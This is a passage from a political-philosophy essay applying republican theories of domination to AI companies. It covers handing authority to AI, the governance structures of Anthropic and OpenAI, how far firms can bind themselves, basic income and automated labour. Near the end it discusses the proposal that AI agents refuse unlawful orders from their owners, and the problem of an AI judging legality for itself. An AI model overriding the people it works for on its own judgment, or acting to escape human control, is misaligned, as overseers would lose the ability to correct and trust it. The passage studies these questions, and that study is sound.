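Hamilton applies the republican idea of freedom to algorithms that people already use, mostly in advertising and social media. In one of the slighter examples, a man shopping online for an engagement ring uses a private browser window so that advertisements do not spoil the surprise, and Hamilton compares him to a slave who flatters his master. This example fits critics' complaint about "cheap domination" well. In a more serious case, Elon Musk's social network, X, complied with Turkish leaders' demands to censor some posts before an important election, and the people affected had no way to hold the company to account. In another, Victor Miller used ChatGPT to create a chatbot candidate for mayor, and OpenAI cut off his access to end the bid.

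The companies that make general-purpose AI meet Pettit's first condition in a limited way. They can close an account or withdraw a model that a customer relies on. They can also influence what users believe about their options, which may be the companies' greatest power. But none controls a whole country's payments, hospitals and police, as the provider does.

Competition protects most customers because someone who dislikes one company's chatbot can use another's, though switching is harder for a business that has built its product around one model. Hamilton gives two reasons why leaving a platform may not be enough. Avoiding Google's collection of personal data would mean giving up so much email and online storage that many people could not do their jobs. People who leave a platform also still live under the politicians its remaining users help to elect. The point about elections applies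 to chatbots too, if enough voters get their political information from them.

Governments can hurt AI companies. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to let the US government use its product for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control. President Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a threat to the supply chain and banned it, along with businesses that used its AI, from government contracts. Other AI companies, notably OpenAI, quickly offered to allow the uses Anthropic had refused.

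This check on a company did not make citizens any safer from domination, since the government was punishing a refusal to help it watch them. Competition also worked against citizens, because rivals were waiting to take over the work Anthropic refused. Rival suppliers protect a customer from any one supplier, but when the customer is a government, they also make a supplier's refusal much less effective.

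Laws such as the European Union's Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act limit what technology companies can do with content and data. Hamilton thinks regulators still struggle because the companies work across borders and innovate faster than governments legislate. Courts can force companies to disclose information they would rather keep private. Litigation revealed an old Anthropic slide that described the company's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Directors also answer to shareholders, and at some firms to trusts and charters, but none of these has to represent customers.

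Employees are another check. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that some employees doubted whether certain internal models could ever be safely released. That check may weaken as AI does more of the employees' work. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude had written more than 90 per cent of the company's code by September.

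By Pettit's conditions, AI firms in late 2026 have some dominating power over people who depend heavily on one product, and perhaps over voters. They have much less of this power than the provider, mainly because customers can replace them and public authorities can give them orders. Outsiders have the least control over models the firms do not release, because customers cannot examine those models or stop using them in protest.

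### Handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should hand authority to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers.

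Mills also cited remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei had said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but that in many cases they would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei has often argued for human control of AI and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

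Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he wants people to have agency over the future and had earlier called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Elon Musk repeated his old prediction that people will be "like pet Labradors" to a superintelligence.

Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He said AI should answer to legitimate democratic processes, and society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he opposes letting AI govern but thinks it is clearly desirable in many cases for AI to do a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also said it may make sense to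 slow or stop some uses of AI. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, and *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed. Axios stood by its story, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

Amodei's stated reason is close to the republican one, because he objects to autocracy even when it works well. But his distinction between governing and doing tasks is hard to maintain when the tasks are large enough. The provider's AI only moves money, treats patients and answers emergency calls, but together these tasks amount to a good deal of governing. People who delegate a task are still in charge if they can take it back. If nobody in the country could run the hospitals or the payment system without the AI, people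 could not take those tasks back, even if they had handed them over one at a time and for good reasons.

His rivals' position is also incomplete, because "human control" does not specify which humans. The provider's AI is under human control too, since its directors can make it do whatever they like.

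## Property, income and the ability to walk away

For most of their history, republicans thought people needed to own enough to live on to avoid having a master. A man with his own farm could refuse a landlord or a patron and still eat. Few people now own a farm, so modern republicans look for other things that would let a person say no, such as shares, a guaranteed income or a vote at work.

### Land and the vote

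James Harrington, who defended the liberty of Lucca against Hobbes, argued in *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656) that political power depends on who owns the land. Rulers need an army, which he called "a beast that hath a great belly". If one man owns most of the land, he can feed an army and rule alone. If a few nobles own it, they will share power with a king. If ownership is so widespread that neither one man nor a few can outweigh the rest, the people will govern. Harrington wanted inheritance law to break up the largest estates so that ownership would stay widespread. He applied the same reasoning to individuals, writing elsewhere that a man who "cannot live upon his own must be a servant".

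Jean-Jacques Rousseau put the point as a limit on inequality. In *The Social Contract* (1762), he wrote that no citizen should be rich enough to buy another, and none so poor that he has to sell himself. He thought that the force of circumstances always tends to destroy equality, so legislation should always tend to preserve it. Thomas Jefferson worried more about character. "Dependence begets subservience and venality," he wrote in *Notes on the State of Virginia*, and he preferred farmers to workmen who live by their customers' whims. His 1776 draft of a constitution for Virginia would have given public land to adults who had less than fifty acres. (He lived off the work of several hundred slaves, who were not going to get any.)

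If freedom requires property, a republic can distribute property widely or exclude people without it from politics. Révolution Française's *Republicanism and Basic Income* (2008) names Aristotle and Cicero among those who understood freedom as material independence but would not extend it to everyone. Harrington denied citizenship to servants.

Immanuel Kant worked out the exclusion in the most detail. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he divided citizens into active ones, who may vote, and passive ones, who may not because they depend on someone else for their living. Apprentices, domestic servants and all women were passive. So was a woodcutter who worked in his customer's yard, but a carpenter who sold finished goods was active because he sold a product rather than his labour. Kant had admitted in 1793 that it was somewhat difficult to say what makes a man his own master. He said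 that anyone must be able to work his way up to active citizenship, but did not explain how a woman could. Where coverture applied, the argument was circular, since a wife lacked property because of the law itself.

### Free to choose a master

In 1887 sugar workers around Thibodaux, Louisiana, earned about fifty cents a day, paid in pasteboard tickets that only the plantation shops accepted. Most were Black, and many worked for men who had once owned slaves. The Knights of Labor, the largest workers' organisation in nineteenth-century America, called a strike for 1 November, when frost would soon ruin any uncut cane. *From Slavery to the Cooperative Commonwealth* (Gourevitch 2015) describes how the state militia broke the strike and white vigilantes then spent three days killing strikers and their families. Nobody made a credible count of the dead. Days earlier, the Knights' journal had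 printed a letter from a local organiser who hoped to lease a plantation by January and run it as a cooperative.

The cane cutters were legally free to quit, but the Knights argued that this did not make them free, because a worker without land or tools must sell his labour to somebody. He can refuse any particular employer, but not all of them. George McNeill, one of the movement's leaders, said that such workers "assent but they do not consent". Because they cannot hold out for long, the employer largely sets the hours and the pay. Once hired, they must also follow orders that the contract never mentions, since they have to be at the factory in person to do the work. Workers complained of bosses who abolished the lunch break or sacked people for reading a labour paper.

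McNeill thought that people should sell what they make, not their time. Kant drew the same distinction between the carpenter and the woodcutter to decide who could vote, but the Knights wanted to put everyone in the carpenter's position. Since few people could own a modern factory alone, workers would have to own factories together. The Knights founded about 500 producer cooperatives. In 1882 their journal reprinted, without attribution, Algernon Sidney's lines about the slave of the gentlest master, because they also applied to workers with a kind employer.

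Gourevitch calls the worker's position before he takes a job "structural domination". This fits awkwardly with Pettit's definition of domination, because an unemployed man has no boss yet, so no particular person can interfere with him at work. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, mainstream republicans reply that an economic system gives employers the means to dominate but does not itself dominate anyone. Gourevitch answers that the dominating agents are all those who uphold a distribution of property that leaves most people without any. But this seems to include so many people that each has little power over the worker. It seems enough to say that the man is bound to come under somebody's power, and can object to this before he knows whose.

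The theory also shows that competition between employers gives workers only limited protection, since moving to another firm does not help against conditions that every firm imposes.

### Incomes, shares and votes at work

Pettit's 2007 article "A Republican Right to Basic Income?" argued for paying everyone an unconditional income. Where employers are few and jobs scarce, he wrote, workers without such an income are defenceless against petty abuse and arbitrary dismissal. He insisted that people should have the income as a right, since otherwise they would depend on the goodwill of whoever paid it. Socialists have made a similar case. *Debating Basic Income* (2017) recalls Marx's joke that workers have a "double freedom", to be exploited by the employer of their choice or to go hungry, and argues that a basic income would give them a real alternative to both.

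How much a basic income helps a worker leave a job depends on the amounts involved. Suppose that Rosa packs boxes for $3,000 a month and would need four months to find another job, and that the state pays everyone $1,000 a month, whether they work or not. If she quits, she loses $12,000 in wages with or without the basic income, but the basic income gives her $1,000 a month to live on while she looks for work. She can probably afford to quit if her supervisor gropes her. She is less likely to quit over a lost tea break, so her supervisor can still take it away.

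Critics of basic income build on this weakness. In *Labor Republicanism and the Transformation of Work* (2013), Gourevitch denies that being able to leave is enough to make labour free. Jubb (2008), in *Basic Income, Republican Freedom, and Effective Market Power*, argues that even if a basic income were necessary to protect republican freedom at work, it would not be sufficient. People also stay in jobs for reasons other than money, such as friends, a nearby school or liking the work, and those who want to stay need a way to change their boss's orders.

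In *Republicanism at Work*, Watkins compares making it easier to leave a job with two remedies inside the workplace. "Workplace constitutionalism" restricts what managers may do, as labour law does, while workplace democracy lets workers help decide. These remedies could help with management by algorithm, a recent practice that no income would improve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, algorithms in some warehouses assign the work and cut the hours of anyone who falls behind, and workers usually cannot contest the result. Rosa could leave such a warehouse if she had a basic income. If the workers had a vote, she and her colleagues could make the algorithm set a slower pace, but her colleagues could also outvote her, and she would lose her vote when she left.

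Owning capital would give Rosa a kind of security that neither an income nor a vote provides, because nobody would have to decide each year whether to pay her, and a government that wanted the money back would have to confiscate it. At a return of 4 per cent, she would need $300,000 to draw $1,000 a month. But she could also lose the capital. In the early 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold them for very little, and a small number of people ended up owning much of the country's industry.

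These remedies protect people against different things, so it makes sense to combine them. *Radical Republicanism and the Future of Work*, which defines domination much as O'Shea does, recommends combining public ownership of productive property, workplace democracy, and unconditional income and services.

### What happened when wives could leave

Republicans expect the stronger party to behave better when the weaker one can leave. Changes in American divorce law provide a test. Until about 1970 most states granted a divorce only if one spouse proved the other at fault or both cooperated. An unhappy wife could move out, but she could not remarry or claim a share of the couple's assets. Then state after state introduced unilateral divorce, which one spouse can obtain without the other's consent.

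Stevenson and Wolfers, in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (2006), used the different dates of these reforms to estimate their effects. They compared 36 states and Washington, DC, which changed their laws, with 14 states that had changed theirs earlier or not at all. They used suicide data from 1964 to 1996 and adjusted for lasting differences between states and nationwide changes from year to year. Over the twenty years after reform, women's suicide rate was on average 8 to 10 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been, and the gap grew with time. They found no clear effect on men's suicide rate.

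Stevenson and Wolfers measured domestic violence using two national surveys of couples, from 1976 and 1985. The share of wives whose husbands had been violent in the past year fell by 1.7 percentage points in the reforming states and rose by 2.5 points in the others. The difference is about a third of the average rate, which was just under 12 per cent. Divorces had risen only slightly, so they concluded that many husbands had become less violent because their wives could now leave. Murders of women by their partners fell by about 10 per cent.

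These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, as Stevenson and Wolfers partly acknowledged. By the time of the first survey, 31 states had already changed their laws, so there is no proper measurement of violence before the reforms. The surveys also covered only couples living together, so they could not distinguish husbands who had stopped being violent from violent marriages that had ended. The fall in murders may have begun before the reforms.

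Assamidanov, Khalid and Stockham (2022), in *Revisiting Unilateral Divorce, Health, and Crime*, pointed out that the original method partly compares newly reforming states with states that had reformed earlier. The earlier states are a misleading baseline if their own reforms were still reducing suicide. Using a newer method that avoids such comparisons, they estimated a 15 per cent fall in women's suicide. But when they allowed for other changes, such as those in incomes and employment, the estimate shrank to 7 per cent and they could no longer distinguish it from zero. They found no significant effect on partner homicide either.

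Assamidanov and colleagues conclude that the laws brought women no net benefit. This goes too far, because their estimate is compatible with an effect of 7 per cent as well as with no effect. They also reproduced the domestic violence results almost exactly and did not apply the newer methods to them.

Evidence from other countries is mixed. An unexpected reform in Spain made divorce much easier, and *Domestic Violence and Divorce Law* (Brassiolo 2016) estimates that it reduced conflict between spouses by 30 per cent. Violence fell even among couples who stayed married, as one would expect if the chance of leaving had changed how husbands behaved. In Mexico, *Do Spouses Negotiate in the Shadow of the Law?* (Hoehn-Velasco and Silverio-Murillo 2019) finds that unilateral divorce had no effect on suicide or homicide. A study by Aixa García-Ramos, reported by the science news service idw, found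 that violence against women who stayed married eventually increased there. Some husbands may use violence to stop their wives from leaving.

A right to leave sometimes restrains the stronger party, but it can also provoke him, and a woman may need a refuge and a responsive police force to use it. According to the theory behind the American and Spanish studies, a wife's threat to leave gives her power only if her husband would mind losing her.

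### A dividend that the governor could halve

Alaska has paid its residents an income from a shared resource since 1982. A 1976 constitutional amendment requires the state to put at least a quarter of its oil and mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund and reserves the principal for investment. A statute set a formula for paying part of the fund's earnings to residents as a yearly dividend. In 2016, when low oil prices had caused a large budget deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, which reduced the payment to each eligible Alaskan to $1,022.

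Bill Wielechowski, a state senator, and two former senators sued, arguing that the statute had already committed the money to residents, so the governor had nothing to veto. In *Wielechowski v. State* (2017), the Alaska Supreme Court disagreed. Alaska's constitution generally stops legislators from reserving revenue for a particular purpose in advance, and the court held that the 1976 amendment made no exception for dividends. The legislature must therefore appropriate the money every year, and the dividend competes with schools and roads for funding.

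Alaskans had received the dividend for more than thirty years, under a published formula, and many of them reasonably thought it was theirs. In Hohfeld's terms, they had no immunity, because the legislature and governor could reduce the payment through an ordinary budget decision. The fund's principal is much safer, because spending it would require a constitutional amendment. In later years the payment varied from $992 in 2020 to $3,284 in 2022, a figure that included a one-off sum for energy costs.

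Still, Alaskans elect the people who set the dividend. In 2018 Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising to pay it in full, though the legislature then appropriated much less than the formula required. People who received an income from a private AI holder would have less influence than Alaskans do.

Suppose the firm in the provider example paid Ines $3,000 a month. If her editor bullied her, she could resign that afternoon, which no Knight of Labor could do. But if she then wrote about the firm, it could stop the payments and leave her with no income. The payments would free her from dependence on any employer by making her dependent on the firm. Mary Wollstonecraft's objection to living on a husband's bounty applies to her with little change.

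Pettit thinks the state should support people whose hard-earned skills a new technology makes redundant, partly so that others cannot exploit their plight to push them into contracts that would leave them dominated. This is a reason not to let the firm control the payments. If the law taxed the firm and an independent public body paid Ines, the firm could not punish her by stopping her income. She would then depend on the state, as Alaskans do, and on its ability to keep collecting the tax.

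### When nobody needs the workers

The Thibodaux strikers had some power because their employers would lose the crop without them. The planters threatened to bring in convicts, who could not refuse to work. If they had found enough convicts, the strike would have done them little harm. Advanced AI could take this power away from every worker by giving employers an unlimited supply of replacements that cannot refuse to work.

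*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that rulers would treat people differently if machines could replace workers. Governments build schools and hospitals partly because educated, healthy workers produce more and pay more tax, and companies train staff because they need them. Drago and Laine expect rulers and companies that can get their income from machines to neglect people as many oil states do, a pattern economists call the resource curse. They think firms will first stop hiring junior staff and then replace increasingly senior employees.

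This is close to Kulveit and colleagues' argument about gradual disempowerment, but Drago and Laine pay more attention to investment. A ruler with no use for workers may let the schools decay without oppressing anyone, and people who have learned less will then be even less useful to him.

The comparison with oil is suggestive, though researchers dispute whether the resource curse exists. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over more than a century and reported in 2011 that oil and mineral wealth did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway found its oil after it had become a stable democracy, and put much of the money into a public fund. But Norway's politicians needed votes, and its oil industry still needed Norwegians. Companies would gain nothing by selling to people who have no wages and live on money from those same companies, because the companies would only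 be getting their own money back. This weakens the objection that companies will always need customers.

Drago and Laine want to spread AI widely, so that ordinary people can use it to produce things themselves, and to strengthen democratic institutions before the incentives change. The first remedy resembles Jefferson's proposal to grant fifty acres to people without land, but a person's own AI may produce little compared with a large firm's data centres.

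Others would give the public shares in large firms. Sam Altman proposed an "American Equity Fund" in his essay "Moore's Law for Everything" (2021). Every company above a certain size would hand over 2.5 per cent of its market value each year in shares, and landowners would pay a similar tax in cash. Every adult citizen would receive money and shares from the fund. If companies handed over new shares every year and the public kept them all, the public would own about 22 per cent of each company after ten years and more than half after 28.

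Whether these holdings would make people independent depends on their terms. A single national fund that pays dividends could end up like Alaska's, whose principal is protected but whose payments depend on each year's budget. Shares in people's own names would be harder for a government to take back, but the poor might sell them in a bad year, as many Russians sold their vouchers. A rule against selling would prevent that but would make the shares useless in an emergency. Shares without votes would give people part of the profits but no say in the company's decisions.

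Harrington would have been more concerned with control of the army than with dividends. In his theory, wide ownership of land keeps people free because nobody else can then feed enough soldiers to rule them, but an automated police force does not need food. Even if the citizens of the provider's country owned most of the company's shares and voted to replace the directors, the vote would take effect only if the old directors gave up control or the machines followed the new directors' orders.

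## Whether a dominant power can bind itself

The provider's directors may want to keep control and still be trusted. They could write Ines's income and her right to publish into the firm's charter, and announce that they can no longer take either away. But if they can repeal the charter, she depends on their will as before. If they cannot, something else now enforces it, perhaps a court or a machine that will not carry out their orders, and Ines has to ask who controls that.

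In *Leviathan*, Hobbes argued that a sovereign cannot bind himself by law. He reasoned that a ruler who can repeal any law that troubles him was already free of it. Whoever can bind can release, so "he that is bound to himself only is not bound". He also objected to setting a judge over the sovereign, because a judge with the power to punish the sovereign would be the new sovereign and would need a judge in turn, "and so continually without end".

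Hobbes assumes that each check on power must stand above the last, so the series either never ends or stops at someone unchecked. But checks can also run in a circle. A parliament can refuse a king money, the king can dismiss his ministers, and judges whom neither king nor parliament can dismiss can rule against both. Hobbes knew about mixed government and thought it led to civil war, an understandable view in 1651, after years of civil war in England.

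### Promises and ropes

Pettit agrees with Hobbes that a promise to oneself is not binding. In *On the People's Terms*, he holds that self-restraint does not reduce a master's power, because the master can lift the restraint at will, and that only an outside check or a real incapacity does reduce it. Lovett's 2010 definition leads to the same conclusion for a different reason: a master's private resolution is not a rule that reliably constrains him, and the person subject to his power may not even know about it.

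Ulysses used both a check and an incapacity to bind himself. He had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and told them to tighten the ropes if he begged for release. This worked because he could not reach the knots and the crew would not obey him, but it also put him entirely in the crew's power while the song lasted. The political theorist Jon Elster made Ulysses the standard example of self-binding in 1979, but later doubted that it fitted constitutions. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he argued that people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others, such as their opponents or successors.

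It is hard for a dominant power to make itself unable to interfere when its tools are software. A king who pulled down a fortress gave the town below it several years of relief, because rebuilding took that long. If directors delete the program that freezes accounts, they cannot freeze Ines's account this afternoon, but if their AI can rewrite the program by tonight, they have given up that power for only a few hours. On Pettit's definition, a delay that short hardly matters.

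### Freeing a slave

Livia's master can bind himself, which Hobbes's sovereign cannot do. In classical Roman law, an owner could choose to free a slave before a magistrate, in a ceremony with a rod. This usually made the slave a citizen, and the owner could not simply change his mind afterward. Some owners skipped the ceremony and declared the slave free in a letter or in front of friends. According to the jurist Gaius, people freed in this way had once remained slaves in strict law. They lived in freedom only because the praetor, the magistrate in charge of the courts, stopped their owners from putting them back to work. A statute later gave them a lesser kind of free status.

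A slave owner could bind himself because he did not control the courts. Mill wanted to do something similar for Harriet Taylor, but English law gave a husband no way to give up his powers over his wife.

Lawmakers could still threaten the freedom of former slaves, though. Tacitus reports that in AD 56 senators proposed letting former owners re-enslave freedmen who behaved ungratefully. Nero refused to make a general rule and told the Senate to judge complaints one at a time. In 1806 Virginia passed a law requiring newly freed people to leave the state within a year or risk being sold again.

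A discretionary act can create an immunity if someone stronger than the giver will uphold it, but there is no such party in the provider's country.

### Privileges under independent judges

Lovett considers a ruling group that has always treated everyone else as it pleased, but then writes its privileges down and has independent judges enforce them. If the code demands forty days' unpaid labour a year from every peasant, a lord who demands forty-one now loses in court. Lovett thinks the peasants suffer less domination than before because the rules are reliable, but on Pettit's account they are still dominated because they do not control the rules.

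Whether the lords have bound themselves depends on whether they can amend the code. If they can raise the figure to fifty at their next meeting, the judges protect the peasants only between meetings. If nobody can amend it, the lords have lost their discretion, but the forty days become permanent. Lovett must then say that nobody dominates the peasants, even though they are still robbed every year under the code. Pettit can reply that the state enforcing the code dominates them, but he has some trouble saying whose will they depend on, since no one alive can change the terms.

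David Hume thought a monarchy could achieve a great deal with law alone. McArthur's *Laws Not Men* explains Hume's contrast between barbarous and civilised monarchies. A barbarous king gives his unlimited power to every governor and judge he appoints. In a civilised monarchy, all these officials must follow general laws, and the king alone has no restraint except "custom, example, and the sense of his own interest".

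Hume wanted general laws because he distrusted even well-meaning discretion. He imagined two men disputing an estate, a rich fool with no children and a poor, sensible man with a large family. Anyone who judged the case on its particular merits would give the estate to the poor man, even if the rich man owned it.

The obvious objection is that a king is as fallible as his judges. McArthur suggests in reply that the civilised king only makes laws and leaves individual cases to others, so he has no occasion to favour a friend or ruin an enemy. McArthur admits that Hume never quite spells this out, but it fits Hume's examples of royal oppression. Many of them involve a king acting as a judge, as in the Court of Star Chamber, where royal councillors could fine and imprison people at their discretion. Hume also required the laws to keep working under a foolish king and to settle the succession.

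If the provider's directors could only write rules for all their customers, they could not order anyone to freeze Ines's account. To hurt her, they would have to hurt everyone in the same category. This protection is valuable, and Hume was probably right that people suffer more from the official in their own district than from a distant king. But a category can be very small, such as journalists who have written about the firm's police contracts. The directors could also go back to deciding individual cases whenever they liked, just as a civilised king could.

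### Lending money to a king

Hume also remarked that an absolute prince "may make a bankruptcy when he pleases", and lenders knew this. In 1672 Charles II suspended payment on much of his debt and ruined several of the bankers who had lent to him.

The economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in "Constitutions and Commitment" (1989) that the settlement after the Revolution of 1688 enabled the English Crown to bind itself. The Crown now needed Parliament's agreement to raise and spend money. Parliament met every year, and many property owners and lenders had influence there. A statute of 1701 provided that kings could no longer dismiss judges at will. The English had executed one king and driven out another within forty years, so the threat to remove a third was believable.

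North and Weingast's evidence is that the government could suddenly borrow far more. Its debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest on its long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in 1693 to 3 per cent in the 1730s. On their account, the limits made the Crown stronger, because a king who could not easily default could borrow enough to pay for much longer wars.

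The interest rates are weaker evidence than the growth of the debt. The 14 per cent loan came four years after the settlement, and rates fell slowly from there. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) found that the cost of government borrowing stayed high and unstable for decades and moved mostly with wars and political crises. Gregory Clark (1996) looked at private investments instead. If owners had feared royal seizure before 1688, returns on land should have been high until then and fallen afterwards. He found no such change, and concluded that private property had been fairly secure long before. David Stasavage (2003) argued that lenders trusted the government more when the Whigs, who had close ties to its creditors, controlled Parliament.

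Stasavage's point matters most here because it suggests that lenders trusted the people who controlled Parliament more than they trusted the constitution. None of these critics shows that the king could still default on his own. But the king had hardly bound himself, since it was Parliament that held him to his promises. Nobody had similar power over Parliament, as the American colonists learned from the Declaratory Act.

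### Why a ruler needs people who can depose him

The economist Roger Myerson (2008) explained why a ruler might welcome such limits. In "The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State", a leader needs captains to fight for him and recruits them by promising rewards. Once he has won, he would rather keep the money. If no one can punish him for doing so, the captains will foresee this and refuse to fight. So he needs a court or council where captains can learn that he has cheated one of them and can act together to depose him.

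Suppose a ruler collects 100 a year, pays ten captains 5 each and keeps 50. If he cheats one captain he keeps 55, but if the other nine hear of it and depose him, he gets nothing. Cheating therefore raises his expected income only if the chance of being deposed is below one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. If the captains never meet, the chance may well be below that threshold. A council raises the chance, and because the ruler is then easier to remove, the captains have more reason to trust his promises.

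The bargain protects only the captains. The ruler can still treat peasants as he likes, and may have to take more from them to pay for his promises. The bargain also lapses once machines can do the captains' work.

The examples of Roman masters, English kings and Myerson's captains suggest four questions to ask about any constraint a dominant power places on itself: who can undo it, what they would lose by undoing it, who would notice, and who would enforce it.

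### Anthropic's Trust

AI companies have also bound themselves, and Anthropic's arrangement is unusually elaborate. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public, describes a public benefit corporation whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake, elects and removes a majority of the directors. The seven founders together control 50.1 per cent of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the other directors.

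The Trust's majority depends on a single seat. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), reports that the Trust chooses four directors and the founders can elect three. One of the Trust's four is a "designated" director. If the board's nominating committee rejects the Trust's choice for this seat, or its decision to remove the director without cause, it can put the matter to a vote of employees. A designated director who sided with the founders' three would give them a majority, and the Trust could not remove that director without cause if the committee and employees both objected. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), also reads the filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the Trust. Daniela Amodei, one of the founders, sits on the nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

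*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by lawyers who worked on the arrangement, describes how, under the Trust's original terms, a supermajority of stockholders could also amend it without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to grow as the technology became more powerful. Shortly before the filing, the blogger loops noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) that the trust agreement was not public, which made it hard for outsiders to know how large the majority had to be.

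If the founders overruled the Trust, they would lose some of their reputation and perhaps some of their staff, though they would lose much less if the staff agreed with them. Outsiders would probably notice a formal change, because a listed company has to disclose amendments to its charter, but they might not notice if the Trust simply stopped objecting. The trustees may not see trouble early either. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, and work mainly by choosing directors and giving advice.

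Enforcement is the weakest part. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critique written before the share sale, quotes the lawyers' statement that the company and certain large, long-standing stockholders may enforce the Trust. Those are the parties the Trust is supposed to restrain. Under Delaware law, a stockholder with $2 million of shares in a listed public benefit corporation can sue over the directors' duty to balance interests, but someone without shares who is harmed by the company's conduct cannot.

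As Elster would expect, the arrangement binds outside investors more tightly than it binds the founders. That may still help the public if investors are the main source of pressure to cut corners. But Anthropic says existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, so people like Ines have no part in the choice. The filing also provides for the special shares to eventually be eliminated, which KSL quotes it as saying will "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Such flexibility is sensible, but it is also what Hobbes said no sovereign could give up.

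### OpenAI and the ice cream company

OpenAI's board had a clear right to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so on 17 November 2023. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, recalls that Altman returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him left. The board's opponents lost very little by undoing its decision, and although everyone saw this happen, nobody was in a position to enforce the decision. The employees and investors resembled Myerson's captains, but they used their power to protect the ruler from the people who were meant to check him.

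In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation under a non-profit foundation. Under the terms Delaware's attorney general announced, the foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. The attorney general, whom OpenAI does not employ, must also receive notice of significant changes to the company's governance. But the two boards largely overlapped at the start, so the same people would often be checking themselves.

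Even independent guardians of a company's mission can fail. Fortune (2026) reports that legal scholars worry such guardians may bring about the opposite of what they intend, which the scholars call the Ben & Jerry's risk. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop sales in Israeli-occupied territory. A year later Unilever, which still owned the business, sold the Israeli operation to a local owner who kept selling there. Despite its formal rights, the board sued without getting an injunction and then settled.

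Safety policies are easier to undo than charters, since the company that writes them can rewrite them. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. A new version in February 2026 dropped the promise to pause even if its rivals did not. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both changes are defensible, because a company that stops while its rivals continue may achieve nothing. But people most need such promises to hold when competition is fierce.

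A California law that took effect in January 2026 improves on this a little. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. A developer may still change its framework, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore lets an outsider enforce whatever the company currently promises, though the company still decides most of what to promise, and a $1 million penalty is a weak deterrent for a firm valued at over a trillion dollars.

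### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

Trusts and statutes rely on people to carry out a judgment, but in the provider's country machines do that work. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose in "Law-Following AI" (2025) that developers design AI agents to refuse to break the law, even when their users or owners tell them to. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey their principals and break the law whenever they can get away with it. They also propose that the law place duties directly on AI agents, without necessarily giving them rights. They are especially concerned about AI agents that work for governments.

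If a dominant power bound itself by law, law-following AIs could enforce the binding. If a court tells the provider to unfreeze Ines's account and the directors tell the AI to ignore the court, a law-following AI unfreezes the account. Each such AI would act as an official who cannot be bribed or frightened. Anyone attempting an unlawful coup would also have to do it without the AIs' help.

Whether law-following AI protects Ines depends on who makes the law. In a country where the directors write the statutes, it would give them a civilised monarchy with perfectly obedient magistrates. The AI would refuse a director's order to punish her, but it would punish her the next day if a new statute required it.

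Would-be rulers also tend to make their seizures of power look legal. In March 1933 the German parliament voted by 444 to 94 to let Hitler's government make laws without it. The police had arrested or driven out the Communist deputies, and stormtroopers stood in the hall. An AI would have had to decide whether this was a law. Accepting whatever the official gazette printed would have served Hitler, but judging the vote for itself would have meant holding a power over the constitution that no German court was willing to use.

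The developer could also retrain the AI, and outsiders may be unable to tell that it has changed.

### A constitution that nobody can change

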